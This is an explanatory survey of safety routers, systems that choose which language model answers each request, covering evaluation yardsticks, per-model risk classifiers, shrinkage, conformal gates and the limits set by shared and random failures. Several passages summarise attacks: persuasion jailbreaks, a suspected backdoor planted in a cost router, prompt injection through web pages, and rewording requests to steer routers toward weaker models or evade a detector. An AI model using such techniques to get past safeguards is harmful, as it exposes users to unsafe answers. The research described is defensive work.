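# Routing requests to the safest AI model before an answer is written

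## What a safety router is and what it is judged against

A safety router is the part of an AI service that reads each incoming request and, before any answer is written, picks which of several language models will respond, to make harmful answers rarer. The models it can choose from are its pool. Language models differ considerably in which harmful answers a user can get from them, and they do not all fail on the same requests, so a service that already has several could in principle send each request to one that will handle it well. Whether this works depends on how well the text of a request alone predicts which model would fail.

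### One request, three models

Suppose a service has three models, A, B and C, and a user asks, "Which cleaning products should I never mix, and what happens if I do?" The router converts this text into a list of numbers and uses them to compute a risk score for each model, which estimates the chance that the model would answer this question harmfully. If the scores are 0.04 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.02 for C, the router sends the question to C, which then writes an answer. A and B never run, so nobody at the service finds out what they would have written. To learn whether the router chose well, a developer must have every model answer every request in a test set.

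Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, a study of how researchers score safety routers, use a compact notation for this. The pool holds M models, numbered 1 to M, and x stands for the request. The harm h_i(x) equals 1 if model i answers x harmfully and 0 if it does not. The router has no access to h_i(x). It has a predicted risk s_i(x) for each model, and it serves the model with the smallest one:

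$$\text{chosen model} = \arg\min_i \, s_i(x)$$

The harm rate of a selection rule is the average of h over all requests, using the model the rule picks for each request.

The harm label h_i(x) usually comes from another AI model acting as judge, and judges disagree. On their main chat dataset, Bhatti and Vaddina count an answer as harmful if either of two judges does. A label of 1 covers everything from a crude joke to usable instructions for a poison. Under *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for routing and escalation, a safety-aware router should also weigh how severe a failure would be. The router may also need more context than x contains. Most routers look only at the current message, according to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) by Xue, Zheng and colleagues, so they can't tell whether "How many would be too many?" refers to sweets or sleeping pills. In WildChat, a corpus of a million real chatbot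 interactions, 41% of conversations run over several turns.

### Predicting failures or flagging requests

A failure-predicting router makes a separate prediction for every model, as described above. A risk gate is simpler. It computes a single number r(x) for how sensitive or dangerous the request looks. If r(x) passes a threshold t, the service sends the request to a fallback model that its developers chose in advance. Otherwise, the request goes to the usual model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both deployed risk gates.

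The two designs can fail in different ways. A failure-predicting router must predict whether B would mishandle the question about cleaning products when C would not. A gate only has to recognise that the question is sensitive, which is usually easier. But all of the gate's benefit comes from the fallback model, and the gate has no information about whether the fallback is safer on the requests it receives. If the fallback is poor, even an accurate gate prevents no unsafe answers. In the notation above, a gate gives the usual model the score r(x) and the fallback the constant score t, which assumes that the fallback is equally safe on every request. Evidence that gates recognise dangerous requests is therefore not evidence that anyone can predict which model will fail.

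Some systems sit on the border. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, describe SCRouter, which starts out like a gate. A small classifier estimates the probability w that a request is a security matter, meaning that a good answer would refuse it or resist malicious instructions in it. SCRouter then predicts, for every model, how useful and how secure its answer would be, and combines the two predictions:

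$$\text{quality} = (1-w)\cdot\text{utility} + w\cdot\text{security}$$

The router weighs this quality against cost and picks the best option, which includes a limit on the answer's length. When the weight w is close to 1, it acts as a failure-predicting router, since no developer named the safe model beforehand. The weighting matters because models rank differently on security and utility. Of the 12 models in the study, Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first on security and ninth on utility, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked ninth on security and fourth on utility.

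### Relatives that share the name

Several recent papers have "routing" in their titles but describe systems that don't change which model answers. Instruction routing keeps one model and varies the instructions the service gives it. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a request that suggests a risk of self-harm can activate a handling instruction that gives the model the detected intent. For each request, the method in *Steering Frozen LLMs* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) picks from a fixed set of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model gets before the user's text.

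*HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains the instructions as strings of numbers rather than writing them in words. It does not apply them to requests that look harmless. Risky requests get a shared safety prompt and a blend of prompts for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the shared prompt alone raised the share of safe answers from 54.0% to 91.5%, but scored 5.3 for helpfulness. The blend alone scored 7.4 for helpfulness, but only 71.0% of its answers were safe, which is why HiRoute uses both.

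Detector routing chooses which model checks the text. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) chooses between a small and a large safety guard, a model that classifies text as harmful or not. On one test set, the small guard scored 0.67 and the large one 0.71 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A perfect choice between them for each example would score 0.81 and use the large guard for only 5% of the examples. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist detectors, such as one for cybersecurity, or to none if it looks harmless. Good results from these systems are evidence about detectors, and HiRoute's are evidence about prompts, so neither shows whether choosing the answering model for each request makes a service safer.

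### Routing for cost

Routing was developed mainly to save money. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) asked a cheap model first, had a small trained scorer judge its answer, and moved on to a more expensive model only if the scorer rejected it. This arrangement is called a cascade, and the paper reported matching the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) cites one of its worked examples, in which the saving was four-fifths. *RouteLLM* (2024) chose the model before any answer was written. It learned from people's votes between pairs of chatbots how likely a strong model was to beat a weak one on a given request, and used the strong model only when that was likely enough. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) sorts the field into six families: routing by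 difficulty, by human preference, by clusters of similar requests, by reinforcement learning, by a model's uncertainty, and cascades. The survey is organised around cost and answer quality, and its overview mentions safety as one of the purposes a cascade can serve. Two other 2026 papers cast doubt on cost routers. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) found that several recent routers, including a commercial one, do not reliably beat the best single model, and *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* reports that on a well-chosen pair of models a router performed within noise of random choice.

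A router that saves money can make safety worse. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested RouteLLM-type routers on harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral-7B as the weak one. One router sent 4% of the prompts to GPT-4o and another sent 8%, presumably because harmful requests rarely look difficult. Every attack tested on Mistral-7B succeeded. GPT-4o blocked all the plain prompts, but 60% of the prompts that used persuasion techniques succeeded against it.

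### The yardsticks

A router whose choices lead to two harmful answers in ten requests may be excellent or useless, depending on how many harmful answers the service would have given without it. The table shows an invented example with three models and ten test requests, where a 1 marks a harmful answer. The second column gives each model's harm rate on the earlier data the developer had when setting up the service.

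| | Training harm rate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Test harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Perfect router | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

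A developer who wants one model for every request would pick A, based on the training column. This is the fixed model chosen in advance, and its harm rate on the test is 0.3. The fixed model chosen in hindsight, using the test results, is B, with a harm rate of 0.2. No deployer can choose this way, because it requires the answers to requests that have not come in yet. The perfect router is even less realistic. On every request, it picks a model that does not fail whenever there is one, so it fails only on request 10, where all three models fail. Headroom is the harm rate of the fixed model minus that of the perfect router, which is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B.

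A real router that sends request 3 to B and everything else to A would produce harmful answers on requests 6 and 10, a rate of 0.2. That is a third lower than A's rate but no lower than B's.

Published comparisons do use a baseline chosen in hindsight. Li and colleagues define their "Best Single" as the model with the highest average accuracy across all datasets "in hindsight". Bhatti and Vaddina object that this baseline is picked after seeing the results, while the router must handle requests that were not in its training data. They find the practice harmless for the full pool of that benchmark, but harmful on safety data when the test requests differ in kind from the training requests.

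Headroom is an upper limit on what a router can gain, and a real router may gain far less. Suppose three models each fail on one request in ten, independently and at random. All three fail together on one request in a thousand, so the perfect router has a harm rate of 0.001 and the headroom is 0.099, nearly all the harm. But nothing in the text of the requests predicts these failures, so a real router would gain nothing. Adding models to the pool also lowers the perfect router's harm rate almost automatically, and in Bhatti and Vaddina's pool of 44 models it is zero.

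Researchers also score the predictions separately from the router's choices. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Model A in the table has three failures and seven non-failures, which makes 21 pairs, and a predictor that orders 18 of them correctly has an AUROC of 18/21, or 0.86. A high AUROC does not guarantee good routing, because AUROC for one model compares different requests, while the router compares models on the same request. Adding 0.5 to every score for B would leave B's AUROC unchanged, but the router would hardly ever choose B.

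The choice of test requests matters at least as much. If a developer splits a dataset at random, most test requests closely resemble some in the training data. A test with held-out categories keeps whole kinds of request out of training, such as everything about fraud, to imitate a service whose users send new kinds of request. In Bhatti and Vaddina's study, the same predictor reached an AUROC of 0.856 under random splits and 0.651 with categories held out. They accept the higher figure as legitimate for a service whose traffic stays similar to its training data, but a safety router is needed largely for requests unlike that data.

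A safety router has to be judged on over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, as well as on harm. A router that considered only harm would send every request to a model that declined everything, because that model's harm rate would be zero. In the pool of 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refuses harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

Routing before the answer works poorly against prompt injection, which means hostile instructions placed in material that a model reads, such as a web page or the result of a tool. For example, a user might ask an assistant to compare train fares. The router picks a model based on that harmless request, but the third web page the model opens contains hostile instructions. At best, the router can favour a model that generally resists such attacks, which a developer could have chosen without a router.

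## How routers are trained and what they learn

Training a failure-predicting router starts with a table of harm labels like the invented one above. To fill it in, a developer runs every model in the pool on every training request and has a judge label each answer. Bhatti and Vaddina, who describe in full how they built their router, used existing results from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. In the part they used, two AI judges had marked 44 models' responses to 393 harmful requests, which gives a table of 17,292 cells.

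The table has to be complete. If B never answered the requests about fraud, its harm rate and A's would be measured on different requests. Meeting this requirement can mean discarding most of a dataset. Bhatti and Vaddina used scenarios from AgentDojo, a test environment in which AI agents encounter hostile instructions while they work. When they kept only the scenarios that every configuration had run, 478 of 7,735 remained, all from one of the 15 families of attack.

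### One classifier per model

The next step is to turn each request into numbers, called features. One way is to count words. Bhatti and Vaddina count single words and pairs of neighbouring words, skip very common English words, and give less weight to terms that appear in many requests, a scheme known as TF-IDF. The question about cleaning products becomes a long list of nearly all zeros, with positive entries for terms such as "mix" and "cleaning products". The other way is to have a language model convert the text into a list of several hundred numbers or more, called a sentence embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share no words.

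The developer then fits a separate logistic regression for each model i, which estimates the chance that this model will answer harmfully:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_i\cdot\phi(x)+b_i)}}$$

Here φ(x) is the list of features for request x, w_i holds one weight per feature, and b_i sets model i's general level of risk. Fitting adjusts the weights to match the predicted risks to model i's labels as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights. If A often gave harmful answers to requests that mention malware and C rarely did, "malware" would get a larger weight for A than for C. The router computes all 44 risks for a new request and picks the model with the lowest risk.

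Bhatti and Vaddina divide the requests into five folds, train the classifiers on four, and test them on the fifth, repeating this until every fold has been used for testing. Each of the seven request categories falls entirely within one fold, so the classifiers are always tested on categories they weren't trained on.

Logistic regression needs examples of both harmful and harmless answers. If a model gave no harmful answers in the training folds, its score falls back to its average in training, which is zero. No other model can score lower, so the router would send every request to this one. Using one model for everything may well be the right decision, but that decision can rest on very few observed failures.

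Because the rest of the recipe stays the same, the features are easy to compare. A control that uses only the length of the request reaches an average AUROC of 0.53. MiniLM, an embedding model with 22 million parameters, reaches 0.61, and plain word counts do better at 0.65. An embedding model with 8 billion parameters reaches 0.69 and costs about 1.2% as much to run as a 300-token answer from the cheapest model in the pool. Bhatti and Vaddina also trained a small encoder end to end, rather than fitting a regression on fixed embeddings, and got 0.67.

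These are averages over 44 models. With word counts, AUROC for individual models ranges from about 0.50 to 0.80. For 12 of the 44, the length of the request is a better predictor than its words. A router therefore compares some informative scores with others that are mostly noise.

### Shrinking the predictions

A router that picks the lowest of many noisy scores tends to pick a model whose score is too low by accident. One remedy is to pull each prediction toward that model's average:

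$$s_i^{(\lambda)}(x) = \lambda\, p_i(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\overline{p_i}$$

The second term contains the average predicted risk of model i over all training requests. The parameter λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the individual request gets. At λ = 1, the formula gives the router described so far, which Bhatti and Vaddina call near-universal in the field.

Suppose the average predicted risks are 0.05 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.08 for C. For the question about cleaning products, the individual predictions are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.02, as in the earlier example. For a second request, which asks for a computer virus, they are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.25.

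| λ | Cleaning products: scores for A, B, C | Chosen | Computer virus: scores for A, B, C | Chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.02 | C | 0.30, 0.06, 0.25 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.045, 0.10, 0.05 | A | 0.175, 0.075, 0.165 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.049, 0.092, 0.074 | A | 0.075, 0.087, 0.097 | A |
| 0 | 0.05, 0.09, 0.08 | A | 0.05, 0.09, 0.08 | A |

At λ = 0.5, the router still sends the virus request to a model other than A because the predicted difference is large, but the small difference for the cleaning products request no longer changes its choice. At λ = 0, the formula no longer depends on the request, so every request gets the same three scores and goes to A.

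So a router at λ = 0 is a fixed model chosen in advance, the one with the lowest average *predicted* risk. The usual rule is to choose by observed harm instead. On the HELM data the two rankings are nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.96, but in the full pool of 44 models the two rules gave the same model in only three of five folds.

A developer chooses λ by trying several values within the training data, again with whole groups held out, and keeping the one that gives the least harm. When Bhatti and Vaddina did this, the best value was 0 in every fold for pools of three, five and 44 models. For pools of two, it was 0.2 in one fold in five. The tuned router used more than one model in only 0.5% of the two-model pools they sampled, and in none of the larger ones. With random splits, it used more than one model in 59% to 100% of pools. These results indicate that the predictions were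 too weak to act on when the kind of request was new.

Better predictions don't necessarily change this. On one family of AgentDojo attacks, the predictor's AUROC was 0.88, but tuning still set λ to 0 in all five folds. One configuration in that pool almost never failed, so there was little reason to use another.

### A gate with a guarantee

A deployer still can't tell from any of this how often the router's choices will turn out badly. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) adds a bound on this rate to a router with two models, the cheap Mixtral-8x7B and the expensive GPT-4. The paper uses "safety" to mean correctness on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of knowledge questions. It labels a request unsafe for the cheap model only when Mixtral gets it wrong and GPT-4 gets it right. If both are wrong, the request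 counts as safe, since GPT-4 would not have helped. If the same label were used for harmful answers, a request would also count as safe when both models answer it harmfully.

The gate itself is another logistic regression on sentence embeddings. Its score s(x) estimates the chance that the cheap model is good enough, and the service uses Mixtral whenever s(x) reaches a threshold. The new part is the choice of threshold. Uddin and Bauer set aside calibration requests that played no part in training. For each possible threshold t they count how many of these requests would go to Mixtral and how many of those are violations, meaning requests with the unsafe label. From the two counts they compute a Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on the true rate given a limited sample. They use the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α, the violation rate the deployer will tolerate. With V(t)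 for the true violation rate among requests sent to Mixtral, the guarantee reads:

$$\Pr\big(V(t^*) > \alpha\big) \le \delta$$

For the same observed violation rate, the bound is higher when the sample is smaller. Suppose α is 0.30 and δ is 0.10. If 100 of 400 calibration requests above a threshold are violations, the observed rate is 0.25, the bound is about 0.28, and the threshold qualifies. If 10 of 40 are violations, the rate is the same, but the bound is about 0.36 and the threshold fails.

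On GSM8K with those settings, the gate sent 37% of test questions to Mixtral, and 28.0% of those were violations. A threshold tuned in the usual way, without the safety margin, sent 60% and exceeded the limit, with 31.7% violations. On MMLU, with α at 0.20, the gate sent 90% of questions to Mixtral, with 19.1% violations. The usual method also stayed within the limit on MMLU, with 19.6%.

The guarantee holds only if future requests come from the same mix as the calibration requests, so it lapses when users send new kinds of request. The bound covers the average over all requests sent to the cheap model, so one topic can do much worse than α. Searching through many thresholds also requires that the violation rate never rises as the threshold goes up. Uddin and Bauer found that this held for over 99% of steps. All their results come from a single split of the data.

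They also derive a test of whether a gate can work at all. Let π be the share of requests that are safe for the cheap model. The gate can meet the limit only if, at some threshold, the share of safe requests it lets through exceeds the share of unsafe requests it lets through by at least the factor

$$C = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\,\alpha}$$

For Mixtral on GSM8K this factor is 1.28, and Uddin and Bauer consider anything above 2 typically out of reach for a logistic gate. This kind of guarantee is harder to obtain for rare harms than for mathematics mistakes. Suppose the usual model gives an avoidable harmful answer to 1% of requests and the service's target is 0.1%. Then C is about 10, and the calibration set would need roughly 2,300 requests above the threshold, with no violations, to lower the bound to 0.1% at δ = 0.10.

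### Clusters, instructions and working software

A router can use clusters of similar requests instead of classifiers. The developer groups the training requests by their embeddings and records each model's failure rate in every group. The router sends a new request to the model with the lowest failure rate in the nearest group. To add a model, the developer only has to run it on the training requests and record its failure rates. However, the router sends every request in a group to the same model, even if the group contains both chemistry homework and questions about poisons.

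*Breaking the Tie* (2026) instead uses clusters to clean up the training labels. Success or failure on a single request is a noisy sign of which model suits it, so the method replaces these labels with graded ones based on groups of similar requests and trains a small text classifier on them. It outperforms other routers on mathematics, coding and inference benchmarks, none of which measure harm. The classifier covers the whole pool of models, so adding one requires a recalculation and a router update, though the paper describes the computation as small. Bhatti and Vaddina avoid this by using a separate regression for each model, so a 45th model would need only one more regression.

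PrimeGuard, an early example of instruction routing, requires no training. Manczak and colleagues presented it at a 2024 workshop as "tuning-free routing". Bhatti and Vaddina note that a router working within one model has no best fixed model as a baseline, so its results can't be compared directly with those of a router that picks from a pool of models.

The vLLM Semantic Router is open-source software that a company can install in front of its own models. It classifies each request and picks an eligible model from a pool the operator has configured, which can include both proprietary and open models. Before passing the request on, it runs one classifier to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and another to detect personal information. It can block a flagged request or send it to a particular model. Used this way, it is closer to a risk gate than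 to a failure-predicting router.

### What cost-trained routers do with harmful requests

The cost routers that Kassem and colleagues tested on harmful prompts included three from RouteLLM. These three were trained on 80,000 human votes and 120,000 synthetic examples judged by GPT-4. The first combines learned vectors for the request and the model, the second is a small text classifier based on BERT, and the third is a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B. Kassem and colleagues tested safety with 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, and privacy with 200 prompts from real users that contained personal information, such as health details or job applications.

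The first two are the routers mentioned above that sent 4% and 8% of the plain harmful requests to GPT-4o. The Llama-based router sent 48%, about what random choice would give. On the privacy prompts, the split between the models was roughly even, and Kassem and colleagues found nothing worrying.

The researchers also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock. The router for Meta's models sent 69% of the harmful requests to the larger Llama. The router for Anthropic's models sent 10% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rest to the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku. These figures are hard to interpret because they show only where the requests went. Haiku, for example, may have refused every harmful request it received.

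More generally, these routers learned to recognise topics. Kassem and colleagues built sets of questions so simple that the weak model answers them as well as the strong one, but the routers still sent nearly all the mathematics and coding questions to GPT-4o. One router sent GPT-4o all 1,000 arithmetic problems from a set written for schoolchildren. On another test, the share of mathematics questions going to GPT-4o fell from 100% to zero when the researchers moved the threshold into the range 0.6 to 0.8. This suggests that the router gives all mathematics questions similar scores and hardly separates easy ones from difficult ones.

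Something similar may explain why one router sent 48 harmful requests to the weak model, since 45 of them closely resembled examples in its training data. Kassem and colleagues suspect a backdoor, which somebody could create by planting such examples on purpose. A more innocent explanation seems at least as likely. People who ask for something harmful will often vote against the chatbot that refuses, so a router trained on their votes will learn to send such requests to the chatbot that complies. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a router needs harm labels to reduce harm, and votes about answer quality are a poor substitute.

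### Routers that converge on one model

In the extreme case, a trained router sends almost every request to the same model. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai and Ye, 2026; earlier titled *When Routing Collapses*) studies routers that do this with the strong model, so that the service pays for quality it doesn't need. The paper finds that such routers can retain useful information about what each model is good at, but when the models are nearly tied on a request, a persistent preference for the strong model decides the outcome.

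Lai and Ye's router, EquiRouter, learns the ranking directly. During training, a model that is clearly better for a request has to rank higher, and when several models are equally good within a set tolerance, the cheapest of them has to rank first. This addresses a weakness in many training recipes, including Bhatti and Vaddina's, which trains each regression to predict one model's failures but doesn't train the router to compare models correctly. A safety version of EquiRouter could treat small differences in predicted risk as ties and send those requests to the most helpful of the tied models, but Lai and Ye designed theirs to reduce cost.

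Routers can also converge on the smallest model. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained routers to predict what size of model a request needs. The smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, was the right choice for 79.3% of their 3,000 test requests. They tested one router with all 13 features, one without the length features, and one with only the length features. All three scored 79.3% and almost never chose another model, so the content of the request had little or no influence on the choice.

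That result matters for safety routers because harm labels are often even more imbalanced. If a model fails on one request in a hundred, a classifier that always predicts "no failure" is 99% accurate but useless for routing. Comparing predicted probabilities, as Bhatti and Vaddina do, helps somewhat, since a risk of 0.02 still ranks above a risk of 0.01 even though both are far below one half. It doesn't help if the features contain no information about which model will fail.

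Converging on one model is sensible when tuning drives λ to zero, because the router's predictions did not help in training. Garg and Sagtani's routers lost more by converging. On the same kind of request they had trained on, the collapsed router reached 78.7%, while a perfect choice of model for each request would have reached 86.6%. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the figures were 39.2% and about 83.3%.

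### Blocking requests that mislead the router

A user can also word a request so that the router misjudges it and sends it to a less safe model. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that blocks such requests before they reach the router, without changing the router itself.

RerouteGuard detects manipulated requests by comparing them with ordinary ones. In training, a small language model reads pairs of requests and learns to tell whether both are of the same kind (ordinary or manipulated). Some pairs consist of an ordinary request and its own manipulated version, which teaches the model to detect the manipulation and ignore the subject. In use, RerouteGuard pairs each new request with four ordinary ones from its training data and blocks the request if at least three of the four pairs look mismatched. This takes about nine milliseconds.

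When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on single requests, without the comparison, it flagged more than 85% of ordinary questions from MMLU and GSM8K as manipulated. The version with the comparison was right 99% to 100% of the time on four sets of questions, each half ordinary and half manipulated. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier for harmful content, did no better than chance at this task, and Prompt-Guard, which looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, flagged nearly every ordinary request. A majority vote among four routers did not help either, because a request that misled one usually misled the others.

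Each false alarm blocks a legitimate user. The paper reports an average false alarm rate below 2.5% in its introduction and below 4% in its conclusion. RerouteGuard wrongly flagged about 4% of 11,421 ordinary questions that routers classify as difficult. At that rate, a large service would block many users, so it might do better to send flagged requests to its safest model than to drop them.

A bigger gap is that RerouteGuard was tested on harmless questions manipulated to reach the *more* expensive model. Zhang and colleagues measured how easily harmful requests can be steered toward the weaker model, but they did not report how well RerouteGuard catches those requests. The manipulated test requests were also made with the same three methods as the training examples. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the manipulation to RerouteGuard itself, it stopped every attempt by an attacker who could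 see only the scores. However, 26% to 32% of attempts succeeded when the attacker had full access to its internals.

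## When choosing a model per request can help in theory

A router can change a service's harm rate only on the requests it takes away from the fixed model. On all other requests the fixed model answers just as it would have without a router. Bhatti and Vaddina use this fact as an exact accounting rule, which they don't claim as new. Let f be the fixed model, c the model the router chooses, and ρ the share of requests on which the two differ. On the remaining requests the difference in harm is zero, so the overall difference is the average over the switched requests, multiplied by their share:

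$$E[h_c]-E[h_f] = \rho\cdot(-\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = E[h_f \mid \text{switched}]-E[h_c \mid \text{switched}]$$

The quantity ε is the average gain per switch, meaning how much more often the fixed model would have failed on the switched requests than the models that replaced it.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, a fixed model fails on 3%. The router switches 20% of the requests to another model, which fails on 4% of those.

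| Which requests the router switches | Fixed model would fail on | Replacement fails on | Harmful answers in total | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well chosen | 6% (120) | 4% (80) | 300 − 120 + 80 = 260 | 2.6% |
| Random | 3% (60) | 4% (80) | 300 − 60 + 80 = 320 | 3.2% |
| Badly chosen | 1% (20) | 4% (80) | 300 − 20 + 80 = 360 | 3.6% |

The replacement is equally good in all three rows. The router helps in the first row because it sends away requests on which the fixed model is unusually weak, and does harm in the last because it sends away requests that the fixed model handles well.

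*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026), a study of routing for correct answers, splits the gain further into rescues and losses. A switch rescues a request that the fixed model would have failed, or loses one that it would have got right. In a pilot test on 100 school mathematics problems, keeping the most confident answer from four small models rescued 10% of the problems but lost 13%. The router's net reduction of 40 harmful answers in the first row could come from 40 rescues and no losses, or from 100 rescues and 60 losses. In the second case, 60 users get a harmful answer that they would not have got without the router.

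Bhatti and Vaddina found that, in pools of three models, switching away from a fixed model worked worst on dangerous requests, even though the fixed model often fails on them. They sorted requests into four bands by how many models failed on them. Compared with a fixed model chosen on separate requests, each switch lost an average of 0.7 points in the easiest band and 33 points in the hardest. The difference is partly due to there being more harm at stake in the hardest band, but the pattern remained when they divided by each band's harm rate. A plausible reason is that where most models fail, a switch away from the safest one usually lands on a model that fails.

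### What the text has to reveal

The best router anyone could build would know each model's exact probability of failing, given everything the router can see, and would pick the lowest. Call what it can see z. Its harm rate lies between those of the best fixed model and the perfect router:

$$\min_i E[h_i] \;\ge\; E\big[\min_i P(h_i=1\mid z)\big] \;\ge\; E\big[\min_i h_i\big]$$

Shihab and colleagues prove this ordering for correct answers and the conditions under which each pair is equal. The first two are equal exactly when no other model is safer than the fixed one for any value of z. So choosing a model per request can help only if users send some recognisable kind of request on which another model has a lower risk.

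Suppose half of a service's risky requests concern poisons and half concern fraud. Model A fails on 2% of the poison requests and 8% of the fraud requests, while model B fails on 6% and 3%. Used alone, A has a harm rate of 5% and B has a harm rate of 4.5%. A router that recognises the two topics and uses A for poisons and B for fraud lowers the rate to 2.5%. If B instead failed on 3% of the poison requests and 9% of the fraud requests, A would be safer on both topics. A router that recognises only the topic could then do no better than always using A, even if B would have safely handled many of the requests that A failed.

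Even when a router gains nothing, the text may contain useful information that a better method could find. In the main experiment by Shihab and colleagues, the strongest router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of the headroom. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods and finds that they reach similar accuracy, far below the perfect router's. Larger encoders and more training data helped only modestly. The paper suggests giving routers evidence from a first attempt at the task, such as part of an answer, because the request alone may not reveal some difficulties. This is a reasonable interpretation of the results, but a service that used such evidence would be choosing after a model had started to answer.

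Ties between models also limit the gain. *Routeability Before Routing* (2026) reports that only 1.1% of the questions on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, had a single best model. Ties are probably even more common in safety data, where most models answer most requests harmlessly.

### Failures that come down to chance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same request harmlessly once and harmfully the next time. This creates headroom that no real router can use, as in the earlier example of models that fail at random. If two copies of one model each fail independently on 10% of requests, the perfect router has a harm rate of 1%, while a real router has a rate of 10%.

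*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026) divides the gap between a router and a perfect router into two parts. The first is the gap between the router and one that always picks the model most likely to succeed on each request. A better router could in principle close this part. The second is the remaining gap to the perfect router, which chooses after the results of the models' random draws are known. No router that calls only one model can close this part. In a toy example, ten identical models each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. At least one succeeds 65% of the time, but a router that calls one model can't exceed 10%.

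The 1% figure for the two copies assumes that their random draws are independent. The perfect router would fail on 10% of requests if the copies always failed together, and on none if they never did. Teng-Ruei Chen proves that the individual failure rates alone allow any value in this range. A real router would still fail on 10% of requests in every case.

Chen measured the second part using 30 stored answers to every question from each of 11 open models. Assuming independent draws, it was 0.4 percentage points on the GSM8K mathematics problems, 3.5 on the harder MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond. The models ran at a temperature of 0.2, which allows little randomness, so the effect could be larger in a service that allows more. A companion study of current reasoning models, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), estimates the other part at 1.27 points. This is the gain from choosing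 the model most likely to be right on each question, compared with always using the best single model.

Nobody can separate the two parts with only one answer per model and request. The HELM table of harm labels that Bhatti and Vaddina used has this limitation, as do most routing benchmarks. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) acknowledges that some cases in which the best model fails and another succeeds may depend on which answers the researchers happened to sample. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 5.4% of results changed when the same models answered the same questions twice, with no changes for one model and almost 11% for another.

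*Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), which chooses among ways of running one model, proposes a stricter perfect router that draws every answer twice and counts a choice as successful only if both draws succeed. The paper claims that this removes the luck, but it removes only part of it in the example with two copies. Each copy succeeds twice with probability 0.81, so at least one copy succeeds twice 96.4% of the time, and the router appears to fail on only 3.6% of requests. Choosing a model by its first answer and scoring only the second would give the correct failure rate of 10%.

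### Failures that models share

No router can avoid a harmful answer when every model in the pool would give one. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the rate at which this happens β. Headroom is therefore the fixed model's harm rate minus β. Developers often judge a pool by how strongly the failures of each pair of models correlate, but Chen proves that for three or more models this doesn't determine β. A small example with four requests shows why:

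| Models that fail on request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pool | none | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Second pool | A | B | C | A, B and C |

In both pools, every model fails on two requests and every pair of models fails together on one, as expected if failures were independent, so the correlation is zero for every pair. Yet the perfect router never fails in the first pool and fails on a quarter of the requests in the second.

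Josef Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere between 3% and 8%. The rate for harmful answers could be quite different from this rate for mathematics mistakes, but shared failures seem likely there too, for instance if one jailbreak works on every model in a pool.

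Chen proposes estimating β before training a router. If even a low estimate of β leaves less headroom than the router would cost to run, the router isn't worth building. But a small β doesn't mean that routing will work. In a pool of 15 models with 4.4 points of headroom, Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of every model's strengths and asked it to pick a model for each question, and it picked the best single model every time.

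### The optimizer's curse

Even a fair router can lose a comparison because of how the researcher chose the alternative. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if no single estimate is biased. This is because picking the highest estimate favours options whose estimates are too high as well as options that are good.

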